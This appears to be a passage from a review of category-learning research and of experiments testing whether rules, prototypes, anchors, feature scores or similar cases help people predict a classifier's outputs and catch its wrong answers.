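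Smith and Minda therefore followed students from the first trial. In each of their first two experiments, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups, and a sound after each answer indicated whether it was right. Each group of seven had a prototype, such as "gafuzi" in one and "wysero" in the other, and most of the other members differed from it by one or two letters. For half of the students, each group included an exception, a word that shared five letters with the other group's prototype. Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. They measured fit by the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual proportions, so a lower number means a better fit.

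When the groups contained exceptions, the prototype model fit the students' answers better early in learning. In the second experiment, its average misfit over the first 168 trials was 0.47, against 0.56 for the exemplar model. For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as consistently as they put ordinary members in the right one, despite repeated correction. The exemplar model could not reproduce such good performance on prototypes together with such poor performance on exceptions. By the last 168 of the 560 trials, the students had learned the exceptions, and the exemplar model fit much better, with a misfit of 0.30 against 0.65 for the prototype model.

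The third experiment used eight four-letter words, four in each group, with much less informative prototypes. The prototype model had no advantage at any stage. In the version whose groups no simple sum of features could separate, its misfit late in training was 0.73, against 0.13 for the exemplar model. A fourth experiment, which used drawings of bugs, produced similar patterns, although the exemplar model's late lead on the larger groups fell just short of statistical significance. For large groups without exceptions, the early prototype advantage appeared in the first experiment but not in the second.

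Smith and Minda argue that people shift from prototypes to memorised exemplars, and that category size and structure affect whether and when they do. Nosofsky and Johansen argue instead that people use exemplars throughout but become more sensitive to differences between them. When sensitivity is low, even dissimilar exemplars count, so an item near the middle of its category gets the most support, much as it would from a prototype. Smith and Minda had already let sensitivity change in their basic exemplar model, and it still failed early in learning, so the dispute is partly about which version of the exemplar model to accept. *Categorization* (2016), a review of animal research, objects that exemplar comparison could be too slow in the wild, where a vervet monkey comparing an approaching bird with one remembered eagle after another might not finish before the eagle arrived. In 2020 Mueller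 described the debate between prototypes and exemplars as ongoing.

Rules poorly explained how people classified the nonsense words. In the first experiment, the best single-letter rule had an average misfit of 1.70 for categories with exceptions, compared with 0.50 for the prototype model. But no single letter reliably identified those categories, so we can conclude little from this result about categories that have a good rule.

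Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, reviewed experiments that tested rules against exemplars and concluded that neither theory is right everywhere. People used rules when the items were easy to confuse and exemplars when they were distinct. For example, someone who has seen a 10.2 cm line will hardly recognise it among lines of 10.0 and 10.4 cm, so remembering its label is little use, but she can adopt a cut-off and call every longer line an A. A word or a familiar object is much easier to recognise again. Rouder and Ratcliff propose that people start with rules and gradually find features that distinguish the items. They can then store the items and classify new ones by similarity, without the rule.

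This agrees with Smith and Minda about where learning can end but not about where it starts. The difference may come from the materials. People shown lines of different lengths can immediately try a cut-off length, but those shown nonsense words have six letters to choose from, and no single letter is enough to classify a word.

People also differ in the strategy they use on the same task. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025) used 12 letter strings, in which those ending in "t" were plants and those ending in "k" were animals. "Lonsink" was an animal, and participants then had to classify "lonsint". Someone who had learned the rule would call it a plant, while someone who had memorised whole strings would tend to call it an animal because it looks like "lonsink". The study presents the two strategies as stable differences between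 people that do not depend on working memory. A group average can therefore describe a mixture of strategies that no member used.

### Similar cases can override a known rule

The learners in these experiments had to work out the categories themselves, but an auditor may be given a rule. In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested whether similar cases still influence people who have a rule. They told participants that an imaginary animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "Digger" otherwise. The rule was always right. Participants practised it on eight drawings and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots, which changed the category of only half the animals.

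Participants took longer to classify the new animals that had changed category, made more errors on them, or both. In his doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen adds that participants usually noticed their mistakes at once. He infers that they had not abandoned the rule and may have used it to monitor their answers. When he stressed accuracy, they responded much more slowly, but the effect remained. When he asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half mentioned similarity to an earlier animal. The effect did not occur when he presented the animals as written lists of features. Participants could also resist it when following the old cases would have given the wrong answer for nearly every item.

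Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, argued that the new animals had differed in more than their resemblance to old ones. Any two checks were enough to classify an animal with all three Builder features or none, and all such animals kept their category. Someone who checked the features in the order the rule listed them could also stop after two for every animal that kept its category, but needed all three for every animal that changed. The animals that changed category may therefore simply have taken more work to classify.

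Thibaut and Gelaes repeated the experiment with 24 students, using drawings from a later study by Brooks and a colleague and changing the order of the features to remove the second problem. The rule stayed in view on a sheet of paper throughout. Across all the new animals, students made errors on 3% of those that kept their category and 16% of those that changed. Among the animals that needed three checks, the error rates were 6% and 10%. This difference was not significant, so the experiment did not reproduce the original result.

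The effect of resemblance returned in Thibaut and Gelaes's second experiment, which used 20 students and closer twins. This time they changed the body from round to angular, or from angular to round, and kept the spots the same. A separate group of ten students had judged these twins more similar to the originals 76% of the time. Among animals that needed three checks, the error rate was 3% for twins that kept the original's category and 45% for twins that changed category, even though the students still had the rule in front of them. Thibaut and Gelaes conclude that the resemblance between whole drawings has to be almost perfect to have this effect.

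Later they cut the animals into parts and scattered the parts in random positions on the screen, which should have encouraged students to check the features one at a time. Yet the 47 students misclassified 17% of the animals that kept their category and 32% of those that changed. This evidence is weaker, because the gap was not significantly larger than the corresponding gap in training, but it suggests that a familiar-looking part may be enough to bring back an old label. Similarly, in five experiments with family-resemblance categories, Brooks and Hannah found in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* that familiar-looking features influenced people's classifications more than new-looking ones that satisfied the rule equally well, even when people had the rule from the start.

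Brumby and Hahn describe an experiment in which Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues varied similarity independently of the rule. Participants learned that an object was an A if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. They saw 12 examples, three times each, and then classified 96 new objects. Half of the new objects resembled the examples in features irrelevant to the rule, such as body shape. Every A had the same three relevant features, so each required the same number of checks.

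Participants' average error rates were low, between 5% and 9% across the experiments. But they correctly recognised an A faster when it resembled the examples, by 62 milliseconds in an experiment without feedback and by 114 in one with feedback. This is hard to explain with COVIS, because the implicit system cannot get more answers right than a perfect rule. Brumby and Hahn also tried to reproduce the results with a computer model that could use either a rule or stored exemplars. With feedback, the model learned not to use the exemplars and the difference shrank to 34 milliseconds, whereas people kept responding to similarity even though it didn't help them.

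### Learning a category is not checking a label

The participants in these experiments labeled items themselves rather than judging someone else's label, and in most of the experiments they were then told whether they were right. An auditor starts with a label that may already have influenced her, and she may not learn the correct answer for months, if ever. She also sees exemplars or prototypes chosen by a program, instead of learning them over hundreds of trials. Smith and Minda's students came to rely on exemplars after long practice, but that doesn't show that three unfamiliar cases on a screen would help someone check a fourth.

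Similar cases are not necessarily a good explanation just because people naturally use them. In Thibaut and Gelaes's second experiment, a close resemblance to an old case led people to the wrong answer. But their rule was perfectly predictive, and Allen found that memories of earlier cases helped when the rule was not. An auditor with a faulty rule might therefore do better if a similar case distracts her from it. The effect of similarity vanished with written lists, so it could also be weaker for a table of loan data than for photographs.

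These theories describe how the auditor classifies, and the AI may work quite differently. Mueller argues that people tend to expect an AI to classify as they do, which is often a mistake. An auditor who sorts mushrooms by their resemblance to a typical death cap may assume that the AI does too, and look for its errors among the atypical ones. If the AI instead relies on whether the picker cut the stem, the auditor may miss its errors.

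## Which format helps people predict what a classifier will do?

An auditor who wrongly assumes that a classifier sorts cases as she would can discover her mistake by predicting its output and then checking. If she expects "poisonous" for the cut mushroom and the classifier outputs "edible", she has misunderstood the classifier. Researchers use this exercise, called forward simulation, to test whether explanations prevent such misunderstandings. Three studies tested rules this way, and two of them also tested explanations that show similar or typical cases. Their results appear to conflict, mostly because the studies gave people different tests.

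### Rules and examples for insulin advice

van der Waa and colleagues asked people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and had to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system gave them advice based on fixed rules, such as a higher dose if the temperature was above 26 degrees. Each situation described three factors out of a possible nine. Six of the nine could affect the advice, including alcohol, exercise and sleep, and the other three, such as mood, never did.

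The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The rules gave thresholds, the examples described past situations, and both contrasted the advice with the alternative.

The first experiment divided 45 people into three groups: one saw rules, one saw examples, and one saw no explanation. They went through 18 situations with the system's advice. Then they saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, predicted what the system would advise, and picked the factor they thought would decide it.

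People who had seen rules picked the decisive factor significantly more often than people who had seen examples or no explanations. Examples made no detectable difference. Even the group without explanations was right nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since people could make a good guess between nausea, mood and water intake without an explanation.

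Neither format significantly improved people's predictions of the advice (*p* = 0.264). This is surprising for the rules, since knowing the decisive factor should help. One possible reason is that there were only two answers, so people could often predict the advice correctly while having the wrong factor in mind. Each group also had only 15 people, so the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was about one standard deviation or more. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that if-then rules are not sufficient for predicting a system's behaviour, but their data are also compatible with a moderate benefit. Participants' comments give the conclusion some support. Most said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

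In the second experiment, 45 other people made the decisions themselves, and the system's advice was right only two times in three. The system now used some wrong thresholds, such as 31 degrees instead of 26 and 20 minutes of exercise instead of 17. People first made 18 practice decisions and were told after each one whether they had chosen correctly. They then made 30 more without feedback, while able to see the advice and any explanation.

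Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did, but neither significantly improved their decisions. The increase was clear for examples (*p* < 0.001). It was borderline for rules (*p* = 0.049), and that analysis left out one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (*p* = 0.068), so the experiment doesn't show that examples are more persuasive.

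The rule showed the system's incorrect threshold of 31 degrees. Someone who knew that the correct threshold was 26 could have rejected the advice at 28 degrees, but participants had to work out the correct thresholds from feedback on 18 decisions.

### Anchors and the option to say "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues had 26 students predict the outputs of classifiers using anchors, which are if-then rules that almost guarantee a particular output. The students also used LIME, a method that produces feature scores. All of them had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The study did not include exemplars or prototypes.

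Two of the classifiers used tabular data. One predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether a released prisoner would be re-arrested. Each student used anchors for one and LIME for the other. The students saw ten outputs without explanations and predicted the outputs for ten new cases. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

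| Classifier | Explanations seen | Cases on which students made a prediction | Share of those predictions that were right | Right predictions as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income | One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Income | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |
| Re-arrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Re-arrest | One anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
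| Re-arrest | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

Anchors look worse in the last column, which multiplies the two before it, than in the precision column. After seeing one anchor, students made about as many right predictions about income as before. Their precision rose because they answered "I don't know" where they would otherwise have been wrong. For re-arrest, they made fewer than half as many right predictions as before. An auditor benefits from knowing when she can't predict a classifier, but that doesn't let her predict more of what it does.

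Students usually attempted more predictions with LIME than with anchors, and the precision of their predictions varied much more. The difference was largest for a system that answered questions about pictures. On one picture, 93% of students' predictions were right after they saw an anchor, compared with 57.5% after a LIME explanation. On the income data, students took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor and about 30 seconds without explanations. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everyone did the round without explanations first. Practice can't easily explain the difference between anchors and LIME, because students did the rounds in the same order with both.

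### The same cases before and after an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made people predict every case. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from the dataset Ribeiro and colleagues had used. The explanations were anchors, prototypes, LIME, a path of small edits leading to the opposite output, or a combination of all four.

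In the forward test, students saw 16 cases with their true labels and the network's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then reviewed the original 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. They could not look at the original 16 while predicting. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the network's output for it, then predicted the output for an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

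Before seeing explanations, students predicted 69.7% of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The table shows how these scores changed afterwards.

| Explanation | Change in forward test (percentage points) | Change in counterfactual test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Path to the opposite output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
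| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The only significant change in this table is the improvement with prototypes in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, the only significant change was an improvement of 11.3 points with LIME on the income data. They made 20 such comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance even if explanations had no effect. The estimates are also imprecise. For anchors in the forward test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +11 points, so the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or harm.

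The result for prototypes also needs care because anchors explained an ordinary neural network, while the prototypes belonged to a modified one that classifies cases by comparing them with prototypes. It scores each category by exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the case and the category's nearest prototype in the network's internal representation. The two networks were about equally accurate, but the modified one may have been easier for students to predict. The prototypes students saw also worked much like exemplars, rather than as a single typical case for each category. The review network had 40 prototypes per category, and students saw only the one closest to the case, sometimes with scores for the words that mattered most.

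### Why the studies appear to disagree

Anchors looked very helpful in one study and had no clear effect in the other. Much of the difference comes from what people had to do when a rule didn't apply. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network labeled a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence began "A teary film", so the rule "if the sentence contains 'bittersweet', then positive" didn't cover it. A student in the Anchors study could have answered "I don't know", but Hase and Bansal's students had to choose a label. The correct answer was negative, and 7 of the 13 answers students gave after seeing explanations of various kinds were right.

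The option to answer "I don't know" could have affected the results of the Anchors study. Suppose the students had guessed at random instead, and half of those guesses had been right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on income would have risen from about 54% without explanations to 73% after two anchors, while their accuracy on re-arrest would have been about 71% both times. An experiment that required an answer to every case might therefore have found a large benefit for the income classifier and none for the re-arrest classifier.

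*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that people benefit from knowing where an explanation applies. The researchers showed 252 people mock loan refusals, each with a change that would have led to approval. Some people saw the change as a single set of values, such as an income of $1,000, and others saw it as ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. People who saw ranges answered significantly more questions about the system correctly and were more confident. Whether the explanation appeared as numbers, text or a picture had no significant effect on their understanding. A range resembles the condition of a rule, and a single set of values resembles an exemplar, except that it describes an invented applicant. But a range also contains more information, which could explain the benefit.

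The studies also differ in how much people had to remember. In the Anchors study, students had one or two rules to apply. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people had to draw lessons from 16 explained cases and use them after the cases had disappeared, which some found difficult. van der Waa and colleagues' participants also predicted advice without seeing the explanations. Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was next to the case. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may be useful only when people can see them alongside the case. An auditor usually can, so the forward test may underestimate how much prototypes would help her with the current decision, though it better measures what she would remember for the next one.

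The studies also differed in how well people could do without understanding the classifier. Someone who knows the right answers can predict 95% of the outputs of a classifier that is 95% accurate, but will miss its errors, which are the cases an auditor needs to find. Ribeiro and colleagues tested students on random cases, which allows this strategy. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, the system was always right, so common sense about insulin was enough to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose the cases for their forward test so that the network was wrong on half of them, so anyone who gave the right answers would have scored 50%. Scores on that test are therefore better evidence of whether people understood the network, including its errors.

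In the forward test's before-and-after comparison, students studied the 16 cases twice, the second time with explanations. No group studied them twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the extra study. The extra study would tend to make explanations look more helpful than they were, so it can't account for the lack of clear benefits.

### Feeling that one understands

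Asking auditors which format helps them understand a classifier may not reveal which one helps them predict what it will do. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, this method would have favoured rules, because people who saw rules rated their understanding significantly higher than people without explanations did. But across all participants, the ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (*r* = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant one with how often they picked the decisive factor (*r* = 0.19). In the second experiment, people's sense of whether they could tell good advice from bad was also a poor guide to how well they decided.

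Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network had given its output. On average, students rated anchors, which are rules, above prototypes for tabular income data (5.0 against 4.2), but rated prototypes higher for film reviews (4.5 against 3.9). These ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped students predict the network's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in students' prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

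VanNostrand and colleagues found the opposite in their loan study: people who felt they understood the system, or were more confident in their answers, tended to answer more questions correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* offers a possible reason for the conflict. In its experiment, 200 people predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a curve. A small peak or valley determined the class, and a heatmap highlighted part of the curve. The highlighted part overlapped the peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with different people seeing different levels. Average accuracy was 69% at 100% overlap, 63% at 85%, and close to the chance level of 50% at 70% and 55%.

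People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the match was complete. At 55% overlap, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Feeling that you understand may therefore be informative only when the explanation has high fidelity. This would fit the loan study, whose method guarantees that every applicant within a range gets the promised output. It fits the insulin study less well, because those rules also described the system correctly. But that study had few participants and could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

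In the heatmap experiment, some people also predicted the AI's outputs well without being able to describe the pattern it used. With completely correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Of these 23, 12 described the pattern correctly when asked, 9 gave a wrong pattern and 2 gave none. Van der Waa and colleagues found the reverse with rules, which helped people name the decisive factor without detectably improving their predictions. A high score in forward simulation therefore doesn't show that an auditor can describe a classifier's faults in a report.

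### Newer comparisons and older classifiers

More recent studies that compare formats have often measured people's decisions instead of their predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had participants use explanations, including anchors and similar past cases, to decide on loans. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compares rules with feature scores and counterfactual explanations for an AI that forecasts the outcomes of business processes. In its high-accuracy group, people who saw rules scored 2.27 out of 4 before and 2.23 after the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.88 to 4.07. As in the insulin study, rules seem to have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

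Other researchers study the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to them, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare them with feature scores put into words. Replacing people with language models makes such tests much cheaper, but the models can bypass the explanations, according to the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). If a language model can predict the output from the case alone, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person. The model also doesn't have to remember 16 cases after they have left the screen.

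The older experiments used simple classifiers or none. The insulin system was a short list of rules, and Hase and Bansal's networks were right on only 80% to 84% of cases. The exact scores from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well people would predict a current model. A new classifier may have anchors that apply more or less often, or prototypes that match a case for reasons a person can't see. But people's limitations probably haven't changed much since 2018. People still have to remember explanations that are no longer in view, and a rule still leaves them guessing about cases it doesn't cover.

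## Which format helps people catch a wrong classification?

To test which explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers, and not only predict them, researchers show people an answer with an explanation and record what they decide. Few of these experiments include if-then rules or prototypes. Most compare similar past cases with feature scores or heatmaps. The results for similar cases conflict. In some experiments, they made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In another, people who saw them did much better on the AI's errors than people who saw feature scores. The labels of the similar cases may partly explain the conflict, because they supported the AI's answer in some experiments and exposed its mistakes in another.

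### Similar cases that support the AI's answer

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues report two experiments in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*. In one, 659 people identified handwritten digits, and in the other, 665 people judged whether online reviews were good, average or bad. Each person classified one item while seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers chose the items so that this answer was wrong half the time. Some people also saw the three training items nearest to theirs, all from the category the AI had chosen. Others saw a heatmap or highlighted words, some saw a format closer to written reasons, and the rest saw no explanation.

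Showing people the nearest digits made them more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When the network was confident but wrong, the odds that people answered correctly were about an eighth of the odds without an explanation. A drop that size would take someone from a 50% chance of answering correctly to 11%. The nearest reviews had a weaker effect, making people agree with the AI more often only when the network was uncertain, and they had no detectable effect on accuracy.

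Suppose the AI reads a badly written 9 as a 4. A program that shows the nearest 4s will find some with the same nearly closed top. The auditor correctly sees that each is a 4 and looks like the digit under review. She doesn't see the 9s that look just as similar, because the program selected only cases that support the AI's answer. Cau and colleagues describe a study of handwritten digits by Kenny and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw the nearest examples regarded the AI's errors as less incorrect.

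The explanations also did little to help people tell when the network was uncertain. They judged the network to be confident on 84% of the digits where it was confident and 78% of those where it was not.

The result for confident errors is less certain than the number of participants suggests. Cau and colleagues assigned different digits to each format, so the result for the nearest-neighbour format rests on only two digits. If those two were unusually misleading, the format would look worse than it is.

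Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, avoided this problem by showing the same 12 photographs of birds to all 274 participants. Participants first named each bird's species with the help of reference photographs. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right for seven of the 12 birds, and could change their own. Some also saw the two most similar training photographs, a map showing which pixels had mattered, or a combination of the two.

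| Explanation | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 67% |
| Pixel scores | 33% | 84% | 66% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 65% |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 63% |

The two groups that saw similar photographs gave up significantly more of their right answers than the group without explanations. They also switched to the AI's right answers significantly more often than the group that saw only pixel scores. Similar photographs therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. These differences appeared only among people who, on their own, were at least as accurate as the AI.

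The similar photographs had no labels, but participants could compare them with the reference photographs. For 10 of the 12 birds, both similar photographs showed the species the AI had suggested, so people mostly saw cases that supported the AI, as they had with the digits.

### Similar cases that the AI got wrong

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 26 people, most of whom had often used machine-learning tools. Participants judged either whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions matched a short biography. Each person first decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the AI's answers while thinking aloud. In this second round, eight cases came with feature scores and eight with the two most similar training cases, each labelled with both the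 AI's answer for it and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases participants judged.

Working alone, people were right 61% of the time on incomes and 60% on biographies. With feature scores, they were right 61% and 64% of the time, and with similar cases, 71% on both tasks. The experiment didn't test rules, so it doesn't show whether similar cases would do better than rules. No one saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from the answer alone.

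The results look different when we separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The percentages below show how often people decided correctly. We calculated them from the counts Chen and colleagues published.

| Task and explanation | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, feature scores | 74% | 86% | 36% | 18% |
| Income, similar cases | 72% | 91% | 46% | 38% |
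| Biographies, feature scores | 72% | 89% | 44% | 23% |
| Biographies, similar cases | 63% | 85% | 51% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, people shown similar cases did slightly worse than they had alone. All of their overall improvement came on answers the AI got right. Feature scores improved accuracy by a similar amount when the AI was right but roughly halved it when the AI was wrong. Part of the difference between the formats was there from the start, because people working alone happened to do better on the AI errors that they later saw with similar cases.

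The think-aloud recordings suggest why feature scores did harm. In eight decisions about income, people who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing feature scores. In five of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In the biographies, the scores appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading.

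Similar cases were most useful when they showed that the AI had made mistakes about similar people. Suppose the AI predicts that someone earns above $50,000, and it predicted the same for two people with similar jobs, ages and education who earned less. The auditor learns that the AI makes this mistake about such people, and can infer the likely right answer from their true labels. The next table groups all 208 decisions made with similar cases, again using the published counts.

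| AI's answers on the two similar cases | Decisions | AI wrong on the case under review | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 33 (26%) | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 59 | 22 (37%) | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 23 (100%) | 20 of 23 |

Whenever the AI had misclassified both similar cases, it was also wrong on the case under review, and people usually got that case right. When it had misclassified only one, it was wrong about as often as it was overall, so a single mistake was uninformative. When it had classified both correctly, people missed most of its errors, as they did with the supportive digits.

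The true labels could also help people correct their own mistakes. When both the person and the AI were initially wrong, people ended up with the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions with similar cases, compared with 3 of 47 with feature scores. Sometimes people learned from the similar cases what to look for. One participant rejected the AI's answer "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the two similar biographies, both of professors.

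The complementary performance in this experiment may depend on how often the AI was wrong, as Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra errors. On ordinary test data, the AI was right on 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of biographies. If people handled its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, those shown similar cases would get about 81% of incomes and 76% of biographies right, almost the same as the AI alone. Those shown feature scores would get about 73% right on both. Similar cases would still be the better format, but having people review every decision with them would add almost no accuracy.

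### A rule that the case always passes

Checking a case against an anchor's conditions is almost useless as a test, because the program builds the anchor from conditions the case already meets. The cut mushroom meets the condition in the rule "no cup, then edible", and so would any other poisonous mushroom whose cup stayed in the ground.

A rule that an organisation wrote in advance is a better test because a classification can break it. If a policy allows removing posts only when they give someone's address, people can see that the label "remove" is wrong on a post without one. A label that follows the policy may still be wrong if the policy is bad.

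*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* compares anchors with other formats. Its 288 participants, who had little experience of approving loans, practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it. They earned a small bonus for each right decision. One group had no AI, and a second saw the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and its overall accuracy. Four other groups each saw the same information plus an anchor, three similar applications, feature scores or counterfactuals (invented applications that would have received the opposite answer). The similar applications showed the AI's outputs but not the true labels, so people couldn't see where the AI had been wrong.

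None of the formats significantly improved accuracy. The published results for individual loans pool the formats, so we can't tell whether people shown rules missed fewer errors than people shown similar applications. Overall, participants were bad at catching errors. On average, they agreed with the AI on 77% of its wrong answers and 69% of its right ones.

| Confidence the AI displayed | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
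|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

These are averages over only eight loans, and a single loan accounts for the 72%. Still, the displayed confidence seems to have influenced people's decisions more than whether the AI was right did. The researchers also tested whether people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, used explanations better, but found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait.

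Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another 12 said the rules lacked reasoning or were hard to understand. One participant wrote that the explanation helped in deciding "whether my evaluation of the loan application is more or less correct". That participant was using the AI's rule to check their own judgement, whereas an auditor has to check the AI's.

Counterfactuals may have helped a little. In an exploratory analysis, they widened the gap between how often people agreed with the AI's right answers and how often they agreed with its wrong ones. They were displayed much like the similar applications, except that every counterfactual had the opposite outcome. This fits the idea that a contrasting label makes people reconsider, but the result needs to be replicated because the researchers had not predicted it.

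Direct comparisons of rules and similar cases give mixed results on which leads people to accept more errors. The loan paper summarises a separate stock-trading experiment, published by Cau and others in 2023, in which people followed the AI when it was confident but wrong more often with similar cases than with rules or feature scores. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, similar plates did better than ingredient lists, although those lists were not full rules. In the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, the two formats did not differ significantly in how often people followed the advice.

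Written reasons are not necessarily better. In the digit experiment by Cau and colleagues, the closest format was a computer-generated sentence about the image. When the network was confident, people who read these sentences were less accurate than people given no explanation. The researchers suggest that text may have been at a disadvantage next to pictures. The sentences came from an older kind of text generator, so the result is weak evidence about the more fluent explanations of current language models.

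### Reading one's own reasons into an explanation

People who expect an AI to reason as they do can read their own reasons into its explanations. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage" that was not among the AI's features. Some then objected that the AI had given age too little weight. Another participant saw a biography classified as "professor" with medical words highlighted, decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the answer. But the AI had no category for medical professors, and it used only the words in each biography, not their order.

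This habit can also make people reject right answers. In 95 decisions with feature scores, the person and the AI were both right at first. People then switched to a wrong answer in six of them, mostly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. With similar cases, they switched in none of 88 such decisions. Similar cases leave the auditor less to work out, because she can judge whether two people are alike without deciding how many points an occupation should be worth.

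Casolin and colleagues found signs of the same assumption when they asked participants to predict the AI's answers for four new photographs, using only the explanations. People's predictions were about 10 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if they named the bird they saw and assumed the AI would do the same. The drop was much larger with pixel scores than with similar photographs. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs came from the species it had suggested, people's predictions were 34 points more accurate with the photographs than with the corresponding pixel scores.

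Yet in the first part of the study, similar photographs had made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Two photographs of a crow make it easy to guess that the AI answered "crow", but give no reason to think the bird under review is something else.

### When does an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation must make the AI's answer easy to check. Their maze example meets a strict version of this standard, in which a wrong answer can't have a valid explanation, because nobody can draw an unbroken path to an exit that can't be reached. An anchor fails this strict version because a program can build one for a wrong output just as easily as for a right one. Similar cases drawn only from the AI's chosen category also fail, since a badly written 9 that the AI calls a 4 will still resemble some 4s.

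Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting an error. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when accuracy paid better. Casolin and colleagues object that this research covered only overreliance, which leaves open whether people also rejected more right answers. An explanation that is easy to check is also not enough, since an auditor can check "no cup, then edible" at a glance and still miss the error.

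People can achieve complementary performance without any explanation. In the bird experiment, the group that saw only the AI's answers reached 67%, compared with 60% for people working alone and 58% for the AI. They presumably recognised some birds that the AI got wrong and accepted its help with others. This result doesn't refute Fok and Weld's claim, which is about what an explanation adds, but it does mean that a fair test needs a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. The income and biography experiment had no such group.

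A stronger objection is that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people verify the answer. If the AI got the incomes of two similar people wrong, that doesn't prove what a third person earns, but it is a good reason to distrust the AI's answer. Fok and Weld could accept this, since they want people to defer to the AI only when it is likely to do better than they would. Their thesis would then have to cover explanations that help people estimate the AI's reliability, as well as those that let them check an answer directly.

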